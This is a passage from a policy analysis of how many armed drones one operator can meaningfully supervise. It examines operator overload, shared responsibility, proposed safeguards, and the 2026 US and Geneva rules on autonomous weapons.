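Beyond some number of drones per operator, the operator's approval therefore becomes a formality. If ten requests arrive in one minute, the operator has six seconds for each, far less than the 30 seconds assumed earlier for a proper check.

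The Polish company WB Group says one operator can "effectively control" up to ten Warmate loitering munitions in a coordinated attack. Bode and Watts warn that such an operator could quickly suffer from cognitive overload, especially if time is short. The operator may well be able to fly ten drones, but that would not show that they can judge ten targets.

Each premise is open to challenge, and some of the challenges succeed.

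**One judgement can cover several targets.** An artillery commander who orders a salvo against a column of tanks does not approve each shell or each tank separately. Article 36 accepted this from the start. If ten drones attack ten tanks in an open field, one careful look at the field may be enough, and the operator has as much time for it as someone controlling one drone.

It is difficult to decide where one attack ends and another begins. Article 36 argues that an attack needs limits in space, time or purpose, because otherwise people could treat a whole military operation as a single attack and judge it only once. Combining attacks in this way is more tempting with drones than with artillery, because a drone, unlike a shell, can follow a target to a place that nobody considered when approving the attack.

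Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a tank formation seen by a reconnaissance aircraft 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km away in any direction, so the drones may have to search more than 300 square kilometres. The original approval covered a group of tanks in one place. It is doubtful that it also covers any tank the drones find in that area, especially one parked beside a hospital.

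An operator can make one judgement for several targets if the same facts justify attacking all of them and remain true until impact. For ten vehicles in different streets, the operator would usually need to judge each one separately.

**People make many of the important judgements during planning.** Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, complains that debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on the machine and neglect the human decision to use it. On his view, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it, a weapon can remain under sufficient control even if no operator is involved in the final attack, as long as commanders followed a proper targeting procedure. Commanders would use the weapon only where they could expect it to behave as they intended, and would be to blame if they used it elsewhere.

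Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an event from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, the civilians likely to be nearby, whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and how well the operators are trained. A commander could follow a procedure that requires considering all of this and still not understand the answers.

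Planning also works much better for some targets than for others. It can replace a judgement made just before the strike only on facts that are unlikely to change after the plan is made. Analysts can spend days studying a refinery because it will be in the same place next week, though the number of workers on the site may change with the shift. A truck may leave within minutes, and a soldier can surrender within seconds.

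**Software can shorten the operator's check of each attack.** If a proper check takes 30 seconds with a raw video feed but only 10 with a better display, one operator could judge three times as many attacks in the same period. This depends on the software providing evidence that helps the operator judge a target, such as where a vehicle has been for the past ten minutes. A label such as "military truck" saves time mostly by giving the operator a reason not to look, which is the automation bias that worries Sharkey.

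Suppose, for illustration, that an operator catches 80 per cent of the software's wrong suggestions in a 30-second check but only 20 per cent in a quick glance. The glance lets through four times as many mistakes, so the software would have to make a quarter as many wrong suggestions to keep the number of wrongful attacks the same.

The software might be that good one day, or already be that good at recognising some kinds of target. Whether that would be enough depends on how people understand meaningful human control, and Horowitz and Scharre identify two competing views. Some people see it as a way to ensure that attacks comply with the existing laws of war. On that view, better software can justify less checking. Others see it as a separate requirement, which a weapon would have to meet even if it never broke those laws. They would still want a person to judge the attack, because they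 think someone must be morally responsible for a decision to kill.

For now, the first view gives little support to high ratios either. Nobody has published how often operators of several attack drones approve wrong targets, so an army cannot show that its software makes up for the shorter checks.

The most damaging objection to the third premise is that drones do not have to strike together. A Lasar's Group pilot whose five bombers arrive one after another can give each strike as much attention as a pilot with a single bomber. Adding drones reduces the time the pilot has for each attack only when several decisions are due at once.

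However, commanders often have reasons to attack all at once, so a unit that staggers its strikes in training may stop doing so in its first serious battle. The objection therefore holds if the staggering is enforced, for example by software that blocks a second final approach until the first has ended, but it is much weaker if it depends on the operator's good intentions.

Given these objections, the argument still applies, but to the number of separate judgements due at the same time rather than the number of drones. The ratio of drones to operators is a warning sign because adding drones usually makes it easier to overload one person with decisions.

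### Four cases

The following cases apply the tests to ratios that manufacturers and armed forces have demonstrated or claimed. Their details are assumptions, because public accounts of systems such as Nemyx and Atlas do not make clear how a person approves each target.

| Case | Information | Time | Power to intervene | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1, with a poor picture and a tired pilot | Fails | Doubtful | Passes while the link works | Doubtful for the pilot |
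| 1:3, with targets chosen before release | Passes if the pictures are clear | Passes | Depends on the link and on when the drones dive | Passes |
| 1:10, with machine detection and one confirmation | Usually fails | Usually fails | Weak if the choice is all or nothing | Doubtful for the operator |
| 1:96, with targets chosen on board | Fails for individual targets | Fails for individual targets | Weak | Possible only for the commander |

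In the 1:1 case, a pilot at the end of a long shift is flying an FPV drone with two minutes of battery left and a video feed that is breaking up. The pilot sees a man near some trees, cannot tell whether he is carrying a rifle or a spade, and attacks. This pilot has more direct control over the drone than anyone in the other three cases and can steer away until the last moment. But the approval was nominal, because the pilot would have attacked whichever object the man was carrying. A lower ratio would not help, since there is only one drone. The pilot needs a clearer picture, rest, or a colleague with the authority to stop the attack.

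The operator in the 1:3 case looks at three vehicles for 30 seconds each and then releases three drones. The check on the first vehicle is one minute old by then, which is acceptable if the drones are close and the area is quiet. Control is weakest if all three drones dive at the same moment, because the operator can watch only one of them properly. If each final run lasts 12 seconds, flying them one after another would take 36 seconds and let the operator watch all three. The operator would then have better control than the tired pilot, despite having three times as many drones.

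The 1:10 case depends mostly on what the software has found. Suppose it marks ten vehicles on the screen, and the operator studies them for 30 seconds before pressing one button. If they are tanks travelling together on an empty road, the operator is making one judgement and can pass the information and time tests. If they are scattered around a town, the operator has to judge each one separately, and an average of three seconds per vehicle is too short to do that well.

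The button's design can also distort the operator's decision. Suppose nine of the vehicles look like military trucks and one might be a school bus. If the operator can only accept or reject the whole group, sparing the bus means letting nine trucks go. An operator under pressure will be tempted to decide that the bus is probably a truck. Letting the operator remove one target from the group takes almost no effort and greatly improves their ability to intervene.

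In the 1:96 case, the operator draws a box on a map and software on the drones chooses what to attack inside it. The operator never sees the individual targets and so can approve only the box. Article 36 used a similar example in 2013, a sensor-fused artillery shell that searches a limited area for something that matches the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match it too. The commander's control comes from keeping the area small and the time short, and from knowing what else is in the area.

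Ninety-six drones searching a town for an hour would fail all four tests, except that the commander who sent them might be held responsible. The same drones searching a small area of open sea for warships for ten minutes could come close to passing, because the commander could find out beforehand whether any civilian ships were in the area, and a warship is much easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes.

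Control can be better still if people choose the targets beforehand. Suppose analysts spend several days studying 96 ammunition bunkers, and a commander then sends one drone to each. The ratio is 1:96 and the operator on duty may do little except watch the map, but every bunker has received far more human attention than the man near the trees did.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

A person in the loop can fairly be held responsible for harm only if they had a fair chance to prevent it. Keeping a person in the loop is often supposed to solve the problem of responsibility, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the view that it helps ensure an actual person is accountable for what an AI system does. But it is easy to make someone accountable on paper without giving them that chance.

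The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure but had little control over the system. As a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to the system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre raises a similar worry about weapons. Leaving the final decision to a controller may make that person formally but not actually responsible, and institutions may pressure soldiers to accept this.

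The operator in the 1:10 case is an obvious candidate for blame. After a strike on a school bus, the log records that the operator looked at the screen for 30 seconds and pressed "confirm". It probably doesn't record that a commander assigned ten drones to one person, that a designer left out the option of removing a single target, or that the unit expected an answer within half a minute. Investigators who rely only on the log will blame the person who had the least influence over these decisions.

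Operators should still bear some responsibility. A pilot who clearly sees a cyclist and attacks anyway is to blame, however bad the equipment, and so is an operator who has time to check but watches a film instead. Blame should depend on whether the operator could reasonably have done better in the conditions that other people created.

Commanders have substantial control over attack drones because they decide how many each operator gets, how long shifts last, where the drones may search and what happens when the link fails. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human control among designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators may in some ways have the least. Designers choose the training data and the display, while commanders set limits and arrange training. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if they can, but tiredness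 or a poor interface may make their intervention symbolic.

Existing practice supports the idea that control can belong to a chain of people. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a pilot who bombs a planned target may not have identified or selected it, because lawyers, staff and commanders did that. Each is responsible for their own part. Not everyone needs the complete picture, but relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly.

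When many people share responsibility for a weapon, the danger is that none of them ends up responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen even when nobody intends to misuse the weapon. The programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon then fails the tracing condition, because no one person has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of responsibility.

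The same problem would arise if the swarm went on to attack the scattered tanks unlawfully. Just Security notes that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target could be held responsible. The commander could say that the approval covered something else, and the operator could say that the commander had already approved the attack.

Before a mission, the chain of command needs to settle who approves the targets, who may extend that approval and who must stop the attack if the facts change. Whoever decides how many drones each operator controls should also have to justify that number afterwards. Commanders would then share the blame for a rushed approval, which would discourage them from assigning more drones than an operator can supervise, even if the operator can fly them all.

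### What might keep approval from becoming nominal

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of approvals open at once. If an operator can have only three requests waiting, the other drones have to keep circling, return home or go to another operator. This is better than limiting the number of drones, because it still allows arrangements such as five bombers arriving one after another. Commanders will also see the waiting drones and know that the operator is overloaded. However, some targets will escape, and a drone with little battery left may be lost.

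A **minimum checking time** would stop an operator from approving ten targets in ten seconds, for example by keeping the confirm button inactive for the first 20 or 30 seconds. Sharkey requires "sufficient time for deliberation" but does not say how many seconds that is, and no single number would suit both a tank in a desert and a van in a village. A timer also can't make an operator think. A bored operator may look away until the button lights up, which is close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The timer would probably work best alongside a question that the operator can answer only by looking, such as whether there are people near the target.

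A **second approver** helps if both people see the target and judge it separately. If one careful person misses 20 per cent of wrong suggestions, as in the earlier illustration, two who judge independently would both miss only 4 per cent. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time, that rises to 12 per cent. Hiding the first answer until the second person has decided would reduce the copying.

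The extra person cancels some of the staff savings expected from one-to-many control. An army could reserve the second check for harder cases, such as targets in towns or human targets, but someone would have to decide which cases are hard. If the software's confidence score were used to decide, the second check would miss errors that received high scores.

**Limits on area and duration** are the most widely supported remedy for weapons that choose their own targets. Bode and Watts recommend both, and would ban loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons from populated areas. Halving the radius of a search cuts the ground it covers to a quarter. A shorter search also leaves less time for civilians to enter the area. If civilian vehicles enter at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 18 per cent during a two-minute search and 86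 per cent during a 20-minute search.

These limits do not make a bad target description safe, because a drone can mistake tractors for tanks even in a small field within a minute. Some organisations would therefore also limit what such weapons may attack. Article 36 (2024) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both recommend prohibiting systems that target people directly. ICRC (2026) would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a house that soldiers are using. Anews reports that treaty talks have not yet turned these proposals into binding rules.

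Such a restriction would remove many of the hardest judgements from the software, since nobody would rely on it to tell a fighter from a civilian. It would not address operators who approve attacks on people one by one or in a hurry. Limits on open approvals are more useful for those operators.

The remaining remedy is to require the operator's approval for every attack, so that the drone does not attack by default if the operator is busy, distracted or out of contact. Sharkey rejects systems that attack unless someone objects, partly because the laws of war are supposed to favour protecting civilians in cases of doubt. Requiring approval also removes some of the pressure to hurry, because the operator can take another minute to look at a van if needed.

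The default should apply to each new target, even if the operator has already approved others in the same area. It is harder to apply once a drone has locked on, because any jammer could stop the attack. A reasonable compromise would let the drone finish an attack on a clearly military object if the drone is only a few seconds away, and otherwise make it break off. Before approving the target, the operator would need to know how long the drone might continue alone.

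## What law and military policy require of the operator

Armed forces could adopt most of these safeguards now, but few rules require them to. Neither the law of armed conflict nor American weapons policy sets a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for checking a target. Both also allow some weapons that cannot be recalled after launch. The only fixed ratio of drones to operators comes from civil aviation.

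| Rule | Status | Operator ratio | Checking time | Power to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Treaty, binding on its parties | None | None, but attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify the target | People must cancel an attack that proves unlawful, if they can |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | None | None | A weapon that can't finish within the intended time and area must stop or get new input from an operator |
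| US Senate committee's text (2026) | Draft law | None | None | Systems must include a way to intervene or terminate |
| Geneva expert group's elements (2026) | Not binding | None | None | People may exercise control directly or indirectly |
| US civil drone rules, Part 107 | Binding regulation | 1:1 without a waiver | Not applicable | The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft |

### The law of armed conflict

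The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives but not on civilians, and attackers must assume a person is a civilian if they are unsure. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions, in Article 57, sets out the practical steps needed to comply with the other two.

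Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not, but customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains much the same core rules.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive. However much of the work the software does, these duties fall on people, including both the commander who sends the drones and the operator who picks a target.

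"Feasible" precautions are generally those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, and they include the choice of weapons and tactics. An operator with six seconds per target can't feasibly do much, but a commander who caused that shortage of time by giving one person ten drones would have a weak excuse if a second operator was available. This is probably the closest existing law comes to limiting the operator ratio, though it applies case by case and sets no number for commanders to follow in advance.

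The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle whether one approval that releases ten drones is one attack or ten. The answer can change the proportionality calculation. Suppose an operator sends ten drones at ten military trucks. Nine trucks are on an empty road and the tenth is beside a crowded bus stop, where the strike would probably kill five people. Those five deaths are weighed against all ten trucks if the release is one attack, but against only the tenth truck if each strike is a separate attack.

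Britain and several of its allies have declared that they judge military advantage from an attack as a whole, rather than from isolated parts of it. That favours counting the ten drones together, but it doesn't excuse hitting the tenth truck. The attackers must still take feasible precautions, and leaving out one truck is easy only if the software allows it. A confirm button that approves either all ten strikes or none therefore creates a legal problem as well as a moral one.

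The Protocol also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. An operator who approved attacks by area, drawing a box around a town and releasing drones on whatever they found inside, might well break this rule. Approving a batch of attacks on ten separately marked military targets in the same town would not break it, although the other rules would still apply to each target.

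### Does the law require an abort button?

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not specify who must do this. Britain has said it understands the duty to extend only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, an operator who can't abort because the link has failed has no duty to do so.

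The law does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. Even the ICRC, which wants much stricter rules for autonomous weapons, does not read existing law as requiring constant control. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, the ICRC told delegates that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

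This moves much of the burden to planning. A drone that may fly on for 72 seconds after losing contact could be lawful over an empty plain, where a planner can foresee everything it might hit. The planner can't foresee that over a busy road, and an abort button that needs a good radio link would not fix the problem.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Just Security explains that the directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

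| Category | Who selects the target | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who selects individual targets or a "specific target group" | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Human out of the loop, unless an operator supervises |

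The Directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It permits autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that extra review, and so are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles.

The exemption gives a manufacturer or a military unit a good reason to keep a weapon in the semi-autonomous category. The number of drones per operator does not affect the category. If an operator marks four vehicles and releases four drones, the system is semi-autonomous, and it would still be semi-autonomous with forty of each, even if the operator looked at each vehicle for only two seconds. A drone that searches a wood for any tank counts as autonomous, even if it is the only drone its operator has to watch.

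Whether a weapon needs senior review therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The Directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but notes that the Pentagon has not clearly said how tightly bound a group must be. If such a broad class counted, one person could approve it once for any number of drones, and the weapons would still be exempt from senior review.

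The Directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". The American delegation told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. This is a reasonable answer, since a warship under missile attack and a drone over a village need different rules. But it leaves an operator who has been given too many drones with nothing specific to point to. (The standard also does not require constant control of the weapon.)

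The Directive is more concrete about aborting. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If they can't, they must break off or obtain further input. This limits when and where a drone that has lost contact can attack, but people set those limits. The clause is easier to satisfy when a commander allows an hour and a whole district than when the limits are two minutes and a field.

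Some weapons could also change category without hardware changes. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. If a military removed that step, the operator would watch attacks instead of approving them.

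### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

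As of early December, the 2023 version of the Directive appears to be the latest one available to the public, but it may no longer be in force. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the Directive, so the lack of a public revision is weak evidence that none exists.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the signing. He worried that a hurried revision could weaken the requirements that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow termination and resist enemy manipulation. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the bodies behind the Orchestrator competition, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He was partly concerned for American troops, since a drone that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one could also mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one.

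The Pentagon had already changed another part of American policy in April 2026, when it approved, without announcing it, a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, but it envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

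Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the passage on AI, because the official described the present and the passage is in a chapter about the future. But the public Directive does not require the practice the official described. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also vague, since it could mean checking every target or giving one order to a hundred drones.

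The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It does include new material on reducing civilian harm. A shift from initiating attacks to monitoring them matters most for operators with many drones, because while an operator is busy with one drone, the others attack by default.

### What the Senate committee proposed

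Congress may put more of this into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but tries to give it some content. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

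- allow human operators to supervise them
- include methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The requirement for adequate monitoring data could indirectly limit how many drones one operator controls. If a screen can show only three usable video feeds, it is hard to argue that its operator has adequate data on thirty drones. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that a map with thirty markers is adequate, and the draft has no test for which data are adequate.

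It is also unclear whether the requirement for a way to terminate an attack applies only to a drone's design or to conditions in combat. A drone that finishes its attack after jamming has cut the link has a termination method that no longer works. Such drones would meet the requirement if it applied only to design, but applying it to combat conditions would rule out much of the terminal guidance that has made drones useful in Ukraine. Congress would probably not intend that, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

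Keeping records of target selection would be a clear improvement because after a strike on a school bus, for example, investigators could see how the software had labeled the bus as well as the operator's click. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which might eventually show how often operators approve wrong targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

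The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

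At that point the Senate still had to pass a bill and the two chambers had to agree on a joint text, so the committee's wording could change or be dropped. Congress often finishes this bill in December.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. On the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, a group of government experts adopted a report that sets out elements for a possible agreement. The elements are not binding, but they affirm that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment".

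The elements distinguish attacks on a "specific group of targets" from attacks in which the weapon selects the targets, a distinction especially relevant to one-to-many control. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to attack, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

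A batch attack on ten marked vehicles would therefore appear to fall outside the definition, and an attack on any tank found in a wood would appear to fall inside it. Like the Pentagon's categories, this boundary depends on who picks the targets, not on how many the operator handles. The Geneva definition is broader in one respect, because it covers what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A policy of keeping a person in the loop may therefore not take a capable weapon out of it.

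Delegates argued at length about the order of the words in "human judgment and control", the phrase used in earlier drafts. Israel objected that it could suggest continuous control of the weapon. It preferred "control and human judgment", because people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Greece had preferred the original order but accepted the change once the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", as it would be if an operator confirmed ten targets without looking at them.

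Singapore objected on practical grounds to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It said that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, and a human would not have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring constant control of interceptors, but it is much less persuasive for drones that circle a village for 20 minutes. An operator of such drones is short of time mainly if the army has assigned too many to one person.

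The talks came closest to a numerical limit with a clause on the "number of engagements". Human Rights Watch (2026) listed it among the operational restrictions in the draft before the September session, alongside limits on scale, type of target, time and space. The chair's later suggestions omitted it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it restored, and the ICRC argued that it gave concrete guidance on what "scale" means.

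The ICRC acknowledged that the draft measures set no precise thresholds, such as a maximum area or time, and argued that they should not be weakened further because they were already so general. Canada, by contrast, said that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

The adopted text was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing the reference to predictability matters most for human control, because a person who approves an area in advance relies on knowing how the weapon will behave there. The chair said the elements still require people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, a requirement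 that partly overlaps with predictability.

Turkey, where Kargu is made, joined the consensus and stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. The elements would therefore give a Turkish operator of several Kargus no new power to abort.

### The November conference

The next step was a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

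Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. It began as a "framework protocol", became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by 2 a.m. was simply an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. the delegates had replaced it with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions.

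The expert group received a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. That is formally true, but any binding protocol would need Russia's consent, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". Løvold concludes that states serious about a binding agreement will have to pursue it elsewhere.

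The main positions differ more over binding rules than over whether humans should have some control.

- **The ICRC** wants a binding treaty that includes its proposed limits on targets. To explain why it would allow only objects that are military by nature, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while, which may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.
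- **The United States** prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports. It sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement, and then praised the agreed wording on control and human judgement as a critical advance.
- **Russia** told a preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.
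- **China** told the same meeting that it supported the continued development of rules within the Convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. The statement was too general to show whether it would accept a binding limit.
- **Ukraine** was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) ("Russia blocked an agreement on limiting autonomous weapons during UN talks").

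Ukraine's forces depend heavily on these drones, so its position suggests that an army can want the technology and still accept limits on it. But being at war with Russia also gives Ukraine a diplomatic reason to take the opposite side.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the countries with the most attack drones might not join. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that moving them outside the Convention would split the talks between several forums and deepen the divisions.

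### The one-drone rule in civil aviation

Unlike weapons policy, American civil aviation rules limit how many drones one pilot may fly at the same time. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), sets the limit at one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive it if the pilot applies and shows that the flight would be safe. Companies that put on drone light shows use these waivers to fly hundreds of drones at once.

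The FAA has been moving away from the model of one pilot per aircraft. In August 2025 it proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal relies on highly automated drones and places more of the responsibility on the company that operates them.

The civil rule is only partly comparable to rules for weapons, because it exists to prevent collisions and injuries on the ground, and automation can reduce both without anyone having to judge a target. It is therefore a poor reason to limit an army to one drone per person. Still, a civilian who wants to fly two drones at once must first show a regulator that this is safe. The public version of Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a similar case from an American unit that wants one person to approve attacks by ten semi-autonomous drones.

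### Should weapons have a numerical limit?

A numerical limit on drones per operator would be easy to teach and to check after a strike. An investigator can count the drones a commander assigned to an operator, but can't easily determine whether the operator's judgement was "appropriate". A limit would also protect operators from blame for overload, because the commander who exceeded it would clearly be at fault.

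Without a numerical limit, the number of drones per operator can rise gradually. A unit might go from three to five to eight without any single increase looking like a violation. Because there are no published figures on how often operators wrongly approve attacks, a cautious limit would be reasonable.

The main objection to a fixed limit on drones per operator is that it limits the wrong thing. A limit of three drones per operator would forbid one person from controlling five bombers that arrive one after another, but allow two drones that dive at the same moment, which one person can't watch properly. Any single figure would also be either too strict for interceptors that shoot down other drones or too loose for attacks on people in a town.

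Armies could also evade a ratio by changing how they count. If a unit relabelled its navigator as a second operator, 1:10 would become 2:10 without adding any checking. A carrier drone that releases eight small ones might count as one drone or nine. Other countries could not verify the ratio, since the number of drones a station can command may be only a software setting.

A limit on the number of drones per operator might weaken human control. It would restrict only drones that have an operator, so an army short of operators could comply by letting some drones choose targets on their own. The limit would therefore have to come with a rule against drones choosing targets without an operator, and Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules of this kind.

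These objections rule out a single ratio in a treaty, but not all numerical limits. A national military could cap the number of approvals an operator has open at once, and set the cap by type of mission. It could also borrow the waiver from civil aviation. The default would be one open approval, and a unit that wanted more would have to show in tests that its operators still catch the software's wrong suggestions.

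In an international agreement, a limit on the number of engagements per approval would have some of the same effect. If one approval could cover at most four engagements, an attack by ten drones would need three approvals. At 30 seconds each, these would take a minute and a half of human attention instead of half a minute. An operator could still rush all three, and one approval could still cover four vehicles in four different streets, each of which needs its own judgement. But the limit would apply to drones with and without an operator at the controls, so an army could not avoid it by removing the operator. The expert group has until 2028 to restore the clause.
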